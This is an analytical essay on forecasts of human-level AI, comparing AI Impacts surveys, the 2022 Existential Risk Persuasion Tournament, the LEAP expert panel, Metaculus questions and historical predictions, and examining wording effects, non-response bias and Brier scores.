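The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. This is the strangest result in the series because the two events are nearly the same.

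Grace and colleagues suggest several causes without settling on one. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so some FAOL answers may allow for wars or bans. People may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". And they may have estimated when machines would actually replace workers, despite instructions to consider only feasibility.

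The order of the questions also differed. Before giving a date for FAOL, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), so many people named work like their own. They then had a specific hard job in mind when they were asked about all jobs. The HLMI question also covers the hardest task, since its wording includes "every", but nothing prompts the reader to think of it. Many people probably pictured a machine that is good at most things.

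Other results fit the explanation that people give later dates once they have thought about the hardest cases. Walsh's experts had judged seventy occupations before dating HLMI, and they gave later dates than Müller and Bostrom's respondents. In a 2018 survey of conference attendees, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked separately about different shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent gave an even chance of machines being able to do 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50. By these estimates, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%, and the answer to a question about *every* task depends entirely on the last few.

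If that is right, FAOL respondents had thought harder about the question, and their later date deserves more weight than it usually gets. But naming one occupation that is hard to automate may instead fix people's attention on an exception and make them too cautious. The survey results aren't enough to tell which reading is correct. It would help to ask people to name the hardest task before the HLMI question, keeping the rest of the wording the same.

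News reports of the surveys usually lead with the HLMI date. AI Impacts admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that leaving the FAOL answers out of its headline figure was a source of bias. If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, the fair summary of the 2023 round would pool both sets of curves, and the pooled curve would reach 50% somewhere between 2047 and 2116. Quoting only the HLMI date, 2047, favors the wording that produces earlier dates.

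### After human-level machines

In each round, AI Impacts has also asked a few hundred people several questions about what would follow HLMI. In one, they rate how likely a version of Good's argument is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. This version is more specific than Good's, which gave no number or deadline.

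One further question asks for the probability of a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress after 2 years and after 30, and another asks the same about AI that is vastly better than humans.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
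| Intelligence explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Respondents can disagree widely even when the median answer falls in the middle band. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that 12% of respondents thought the intelligence explosion argument quite likely to be correct and 26% thought it quite unlikely, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between.

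These answers about what would happen after HLMI barely changed over the same seven years in which the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Typical respondents thought a rapid explosion was a serious possibility but probably wouldn't happen within two years. They were more confident that technology would speed up within thirty years than that any machine would be vastly better than people by then, so many of them seem to have expected the speedup to come from large numbers of roughly human-level systems.

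The calculation used earlier for Müller and Bostrom's figures can be repeated with the 2023 answers. It gives 0.5 × 0.6, or a 30% chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and vastly better machines follow within thirty years. With the two-year figure it gives 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, which is the closest the survey comes to a forecast of superintelligence before 2050. Starting from the FAOL answers instead moves the first date to 2116 and leaves both percentages unchanged. These estimates are rough because they multiply an averaged curve by a median, and the two come from different sets of respondents. Even so, the probabilities are much lower and the dates much later than 2047 alone would lead a reader to expect.

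### Who answers, and does it matter?

A 15% response rate leaves plenty of room for non-response bias. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post presenting the results, a reader using the name lilly argued that such bias was likely. Many AI researchers don't seem very worried about AI risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently. The commenter was also unpersuaded by the defence that expert surveys usually have low response rates, since a typical response rate can still bias the results.

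Other critics have focused on who runs the survey. In January 2024 *Scientific American* criticized it under the headline "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", partly because of the project's connections to people who worry about those risks. The project does have such connections, and the 2023 paper thanks, among many others, Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on the subject. These ties could plausibly affect which questions the organizers ask and which results they put first. They could affect the answers much less, because the organizers published their questions, registered their analysis plan in advance, and hid the topic in the invitations.

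In *FAQ*, a reply to critics posted before the 2024 results, Grace attributes part of the distrust to misunderstandings about the method, and accepts that AI Impacts had sometimes described it too briefly. The main evidence for her side is in the 2023 paper. About 95% of the people who replied finished the survey, so few left after learning its topic. The researchers found mostly similar response rates across different groups of invitees. They also checked whether people skipped particular questions in a way that would distort the results, and found nothing large.

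None of these checks can show what the 85% who never replied think, but one can calculate how much a given amount of bias would distort the results.

Suppose researchers invite 18,000 people, 900 of whom are deeply concerned about AI and expect HLMI early. If half of the concerned people and 13.5% of the others reply, the survey gets 450 replies from the concerned and about 2,309 from the others, an overall response rate of just over 15%. The concerned group's share rises from 5% of the people invited to 16% of the sample.

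If all the concerned people give HLMI a higher chance of arriving by 2047 than the median respondent does, everyone below the median is unconcerned. With about 2,759 replies, the median is roughly the 1,380th from the bottom, which puts it at the 60th percentile of the 2,309 unconcerned respondents. If all 18,000 had answered, it would have been at their 53rd percentile. The table adds a second case, in which the concerned are a fifth of the profession and less than three times as likely to answer as the unconcerned.

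| | 900 concerned people | 3,600 concerned people |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate of the concerned | 50% | 30% |
| Response rate of the others | 13.5% | 11.7% |
| Concerned share of the sample | 16% | 39% |
| Reported median, as a percentile of the others | 60th | 82nd |
| The same if everyone had answered | 53rd | 63rd |
| True average chance of HLMI by 2047, if the survey reports 50% | 46% | 41% |

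The last row covers the average, which AI Impacts uses for its dates, and assumes that concerned people give an 80% chance of HLMI by 2047. In the first case the survey reports 50% when the whole profession would have said 46%. The 2023 curve rose from 10% to 50% in twenty years, about two points a year, so a four-point error moves the date by two years or slightly more. In the second case the error is nine points, which moves the date by roughly five years, perhaps longer, since such curves tend to flatten as they rise.

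A small group of enthusiasts therefore can't shift the forecast date much, even if they respond at nearly four times the normal rate. A large group could, but the shift would still be well short of the 17 years between the two question formats or the 69 years between tasks and occupations, so wording affects the date more than turnout does. Non-response could also make the date too late, since the sample probably has too few staff from the leading AI companies, whose heads, at least, expect early dates.

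This kind of bias does less harm to comparisons between rounds. If the same sort of person answers each time, the error is about the same in every round and largely cancels out. The fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% weakens that assumption for 2024, and so weakens the case for treating the move from 2047 to 2042 as meaningful.

Framing can be a much larger problem for the questions about extinction, which attract most of the press coverage. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from a study by Karger and others, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily led. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk also tended to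 give higher figures, so Grace and colleagues doubt that seeing more examples would drastically lower researchers' answers. Nobody has tested this on the AI Impacts sample.

### Other polls of AI researchers

Larger samples have the same problems. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The response rate was about 4%, so the replies came from roughly 100,000 invitations. Portfolio correctly notes that the result doesn't contradict AI Impacts, whose 2024 respondents gave a median 10% chance of extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human control. A person can assign a real probability to a disaster and still worry more about something more immediate. The difference in question format also matters for timelines, because an open question measures what people already have on their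 minds, whereas a request for a probability makes them produce one, perhaps for the first time.

A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the society whose fellows Etzioni had polled, published a report on the future of AI research in 2025. The panel had asked whether scaling up current methods, mostly by training larger models on more data with more computing power, was likely to produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% said that it was unlikely or very unlikely. The question did not mention dates, so the result does not show that AGI is far away, though people often quote it as evidence of that. Someone who thinks that scaling will fail might expect a new method next year, or never. Respondents also chose whether to take part, so people with strong opinions on what was by then a heated subject may be overrepresented.

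The most recent poll covers both method and date, but it is very small. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. All of them had written or contributed to papers on AI, including unreviewed preprints. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

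- 22.3% said that AGI already existed.
- 24.3% expected it within two years.
- 19.4% expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9% thought it impossible.

Two-thirds of the sample therefore placed AGI in the past or within the next five years. AI Impacts respondents at the end of 2024 had put HLMI 18 years away. Some of the difference must come from the definitions, since AGI here means AI that can do a wide range of tasks at any cost, while HLMI must do all tasks and meet a condition on cost. Some may come from nearly two more years of progress in AI. The sample is too small and too loosely defined to show how much each contributed. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 people at random, each percentage could be off by as much as ten points.

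Their views on method complicate the comparison with the AAAI panel. Just over half (52.4%) thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% expected AGI within five years or thought it had already arrived, so at least 18% must hold both opinions. Because people can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon, the AAAI result can't be used to infer a date. At least three answers look confused, since 23 people said that AGI existed but only 20 said that current methods were enough to reach it.

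Cybernews also asked directly about superintelligence, defined as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About 6% of respondents thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it would take more than 25. Ten years earlier, 67.5% of the AAAI fellows in Etzioni's poll had chosen "more than 25 years" for a very similar definition. Etzioni polled eminent researchers with long careers, while Cybernews polled anyone who had written a paper, so the two groups might well have disagreed even if asked at the same time.

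## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

Nobody scored the answers to any of these surveys, so a researcher who told AI Impacts that machines would do every task by 2040 will never learn from the surveyors how accurate that guess was. Forecasting tournament organizers try to encourage careful answers by paying for accuracy, asking for written reasons, and including questions that will have a definite answer within a few years. Standing panels put questions to the same people repeatedly, so that a shift in the average reflects people changing their minds rather than different people replying.

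### How accuracy earns a score

Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it had not happened, the score would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

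The rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect to score 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain. But a score on one question is weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster will often give 80% to events that don't happen. Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes many questions, preferably unrelated ones.

According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the political scientist Philip Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers in 2011 entered a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They recruited volunteers online and put the top 2%, the first superforecasters, in teams. Their team won easily, even against the intelligence analysts. Tetlock concluded that willingness to revise a view mattered more than expertise in the subject. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024)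 gives combined scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, which look like Brier scores. The same paper warns that tournament questions have to be far tidier than most real problems. The questions also covered mainly geopolitics and economics, over periods of up to about two years.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Tetlock went on to lead the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and general risks to humanity. The institute wanted to know whether either group could persuade the other. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on the questions from June to October.

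Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts to debate and forecast again. There were 59 questions. Each team summarized its members' main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

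In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute could not pay people for being right about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments suit such questions poorly, because feedback comes slowly and nobody knows which early events are good signs of the later ones. For questions beyond 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which people earn money by predicting what the other participants will forecast. The idea is that someone who weighs the evidence well should also be able to predict what other careful people will conclude.

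The method could also reward people for knowing a group's habits. The superforecasters scored better on it than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts together a lot.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within a five-year period, by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
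| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Even chance of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

The experts in the first two rows specialize in at least one of the risks, and those in the other rows specialize in AI. Only five AI specialists answered the Bostrom questions in full and nine gave a date for advanced AI, so one or two different answers could shift those medians considerably. The wider group of experts gave the same median date for advanced AI, 2046.

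The question about Bostrom would have a clear result because it depended on whether he publicly said that AGI had arrived. The test for "advanced AI" was more mechanical. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play.

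The superforecasters cited the history of overpromising in AI and the possibility that progress would need new breakthroughs. Participants who expected AI sooner pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. They also noted that people who had spent a lot of time on the question tended to give earlier dates. Studying the question may lead people to earlier dates, or people who already expect AI soon may be more likely to study it.

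Participants' answers were inconsistent even after careful deliberation. After the tournament, the institute asked them for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. This time it paid nothing for accuracy. The median superforecaster gave 13%, less than the 20.5% that the group had given for Bostrom's announcement by 2050. Hadshar points out that the later survey's stricter definition can't fully explain the inconsistency. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within fifty years, by 2072.

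### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, an outside account, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that they would converge on good predictions, but they mostly didn't. But the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among the few AI specialists grew by 35%.

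Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The lack of extreme short-run forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2045 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024.

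Participants offered more ordinary explanations in comments on the announcement. One had spent about ninety minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Feedback often took more than a week, by which time this participant had forgotten the question, and the team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had never changed their mind in a comment thread and wanted to argue by voice. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

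The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and it treats AI risk as one of its main causes. The non-response problem is worse here than in the surveys, because joining meant months of work rather than a few minutes with a questionnaire.

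The institute then tested whether better discussion would reduce disagreement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics at 0.1%. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and the two groups barely converged, though Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end.

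The organizers also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The best single question they found was whether an independent body such as METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, would conclude that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would be expected to close only about one of the 25 percentage points between the groups. The skeptics gave this a 1% chance of happening, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

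The skeptics also expected powerful AI. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI systems would outperform people at thinking tasks in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would kill at least half of humanity or cause something similarly bad within the next thousand years, compared with the worried group's 40%. The groups disagreed mainly about how soon the danger would come. A forecast of when AI will match people may therefore be a poor guide to when the forecaster expects AI to have drastic effects.

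### One question, two formats

Alongside the tournament, the institute ran the framing experiment that Grace and colleagues cited. The participants were college-educated members of the public. Those who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%. Those who filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing the odds of various unlikely events gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of about 750,000.

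The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which caused the difference. One commenter thought that percentages steer people towards the range from 1 to 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another suspected the examples and proposed testing this by pairing percentages with rare events and odds with common ones. Nobody knows which answer is closer to the truth, since people may have no settled opinion about an event this unlikely.

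An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since odds would have made the experts' estimate negligible even if they had lowered it by only four orders of magnitude.

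Forecasts of dates probably depend less on the answer format, at least near the median, because "50%" and "1 in 2" mean the same thing to most people. Low probabilities are more doubtful. A superforecaster who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 might have written 1 in 5,000 if the form had allowed odds, without changing the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance.

### Who underestimated AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the actual outcomes. Four of the questions were about AI. Three of them concerned AI performance on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge across academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical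 Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Treating the Olympiad forecasts as answers to a yes-or-no question gives the superforecasters a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

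Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the superforecasters were more skeptical of fast technological change in general, which helped them on climate technology and hurt them on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more.

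The institute also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

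The four AI questions are a small sample, and their results are not independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which affected at least three of the results and probably all four. It is reasonable to conclude that superforecasters in 2022 were too cautious about AI over the next three years, but the results are weak evidence that their 2060 forecast was too late by any particular number of years.

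### A panel that answers every month

The institute began its three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in the summer of 2025. The members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. Members answer new questions each month and explain their reasoning, and the institute repeats some questions later. According to the project's report, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, the panel was needed because company leaders predict that AI will cure all diseases by the 2030s, skeptics expect a modest boost to productivity, and earlier surveys rarely fully quantified what other experts believe.

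In its April and May 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, strictly defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that beat nearly all lawyers and programmers but only matched the average accountant would not qualify. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

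The expert medians give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. Press reports will tend to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, which leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between its 2050 and 2065 values. These figures are rough because they multiply medians that may come from different people.

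The question is also about what panelists will say. They might agree too early because a new model impressed them, or hold out over one occupation long after most other people have stopped arguing. An earlier LEAP question about opinion led to an error. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the answers as the chances of each scenario. If everyone were sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that readers pointed this out, one of them in a full breakdown published under the name titotal, and that the institute revised its report. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability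 that more than half the panel will agree.

In 2022, superforecasters expected a weaker kind of AI to arrive in 2060, 14 years later than the tournament's experts did. By 2026, they had shifted to a slightly earlier date than LEAP's experts for a much more capable AI. The groups had different members, and LEAP's experts are a broader set than the tournament's, so this comparison can't show how much any one person changed their forecast.

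LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. Its ten-point scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

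Some of the panel's short-term forecasts can already be compared with results. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. When the round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

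The same people forecast when AI would complete an eight-hour task. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half doublings. The Mythos preview alone had just doubled the record, so the experts' date implies a sharp slowdown.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Some leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, at least ten years before the year by which the median expert gives strictly defined AGI a 25% chance. That gap doesn't account for the chance that AGI never arrives. Looser definitions of human-level AI explain some of the difference. The panel has underestimated AI in the short run, so its long-run dates are probably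 somewhat late, but its errors so far have been months or a few years.

Murphy and colleagues also attributed about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median date shows.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, update them whenever they like and build a public record of scores. Its two best-known questions on AGI ask when a single system will first pass a set of tests.

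| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; a score in the top quarter on the SAT mathematics exam | At least 75% on every subject in MMLU, and 90% on average |
| Other skills | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car; solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
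| Median, October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Median, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The figures for 2022 come from Hadshar, and those for 2026 from Metaculus's list of AGI questions as of 26 July, when each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The forecast date for general AI moved about eight years earlier, from 18 years away in 2022 to a little over six years away in 2026. The forecast date for weakly general AI hardly moved in almost four years, even though AI did much better than people had expected.

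The likely reason is that the weak question resolves only when someone puts one system through every test, including the Atari game, and publishes the result. Leading models can probably meet its academic requirements easily, but few laboratories have any reason to run the full set. The forecasters may be predicting when someone will run the tests more than when a system could pass them.

Both questions set a bar well below superintelligence. The general version requires a robot that can build a model car, which LEAP's definition does not, but it doesn't require the system to do anyone's job. The lack of a job requirement could explain much of the gap between 2032 and LEAP's 2050. The rest may come from who takes part, since people who forecast AGI in their spare time probably find it more plausible than most people do. In *Forecasting AGI*, Ånestrand (2025) tried to collect every AGI question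 on Metaculus and on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. He then compared their forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which is difficult because each question has its own test.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' test for advanced AI was harder than the weak Metaculus question and easier than the general one. The Metaculus medians at the time implied a date between 2028 and 2040 for an event of that difficulty. The superforecasters predicted 2060, so two groups with good records on scored questions gave forecasts at least twenty years apart for roughly the same event.

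### What a good record is worth

In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record in competitions, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The tournament's superforecasters had just given 1% and 20.5%. The two groups used different tests for AGI, but a thirtyfold difference for 2030 is too large to attribute to definitions alone. Choosing forecasters by their past scores therefore doesn't settle the date, because forecasters with strong records disagree.

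The institute checked whether the more accurate participants in its tournament agreed about long-run risk. It split them into quarters by their scores on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy could be evidence of skill at long-range forecasting, but in this group it did not support either side.

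*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, compared five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years. 80,000 Hours judged none of the groups especially reliable and concluded that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI arriving soon. The agreement is some evidence for shorter timelines, since groups with different incentives all reacted to the same progress. But the groups also read one another's forecasts, and tournament teams cited other people's earlier dates as a reason to move their own.

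No long-range question about AGI has resolved. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. If he hasn't, the superforecasters' 1% and the AI experts' 9% will get nearly the same Brier score, 0.0001 and 0.0081 (lower is better). If he has, both groups will have been badly wrong, with scores of 0.98 and 0.83.

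## Published predictions and how they have fared

Unlike survey respondents and panelists, who are asked for a date, people who publish predictions choose to do so. Someone who expects human-level machines in 2300 has little reason to write a book about it, so published dates are probably earlier than the dates expected by people who don't publish. The record of which predictions came true is also skewed, because later writers tend to collect the famous failures.

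### The early predictions in their own words

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work that a man can do. He argued in the same book that people would still have jobs. Because he was predicting what machines could do rather than what employers would use them for, his claim is close to the full automation of labour (FAOL) as AI Impacts defines it. Simon's date was 1985, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed at the end of 2024 gave 2098.

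Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Three years later, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the book is a better guide to what he believed. The book's prediction was also wrong, if a generation means about thirty years.

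In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to do 10 trillion calculations a second, and that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He was about right on the hardware, since the fastest supercomputers had passed 10 trillion calculations a second by 2002. But no computer had humanlike abilities in 2010, because nobody knew what software would produce them.

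The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Simon, Minsky and Moravec among its failures, but some of its other entries are unfair to the people it quotes. It marks the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrong as of 2023 because he wrote in a 1993 essay that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added in the essay that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so his deadline hasn't passed. The site also faults the inventor Ray Kurzweil for predicting that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted only disputed reports of this by 2019 and gave 2029 as the date it would actually happen. The site classes predictions only as falsified or open, with no category for those that came true.

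Some predictions came true. Kurzweil wrote in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five of its eleven forecasts by September 2026 and scored one as a hit. The hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano put it at 8%, so Yudkowsky's Brier score of 0.71 is only somewhat better than Christiano's 0.85.

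The Ledger's misses also depend on what its editors chose to measure. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. The site marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which was his prediction.

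### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Judging how such predictions fare in general requires a larger collection, chosen without regard to whether the predictions failed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) analysed one in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had paid researchers to gather every prediction about AI they could find since Alan Turing's in 1950. The researchers kept 257, including philosophical arguments that machines can never think. Armstrong and Sotala interpreted 95 of these as giving a date for human-level AI.

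Few of the 95 predictions gave a 50% chance by a specific year, so Armstrong had to use judgement to turn them into dates. He used the midpoint of a range and the median response of a survey. If someone had predicted only a childlike machine or only a superhuman one, he used that date unadjusted, reasoning that there were about as many of each.

More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The pattern was much the same for predictions whose dates had passed as for those still open, and for experts as for non-experts. Forecasters may have favored this range because it is near enough to interest readers and far enough away that few will remember to check, but they may also have been guessing honestly without a good method for finding a date.

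Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation for early dates. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict a technology they hope for will arrive just in time for them to see it. He named it after Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher who had noticed the habit among colleagues hoping to upload their minds, and the journalist Joel Garreau. If the law held for AI, the predicted dates would bunch shortly before the predictors' likely deaths. Armstrong and Sotala assumed that each person would live to 80, compared the year of death this implied with the year the person had predicted for AI, and found no bunching.

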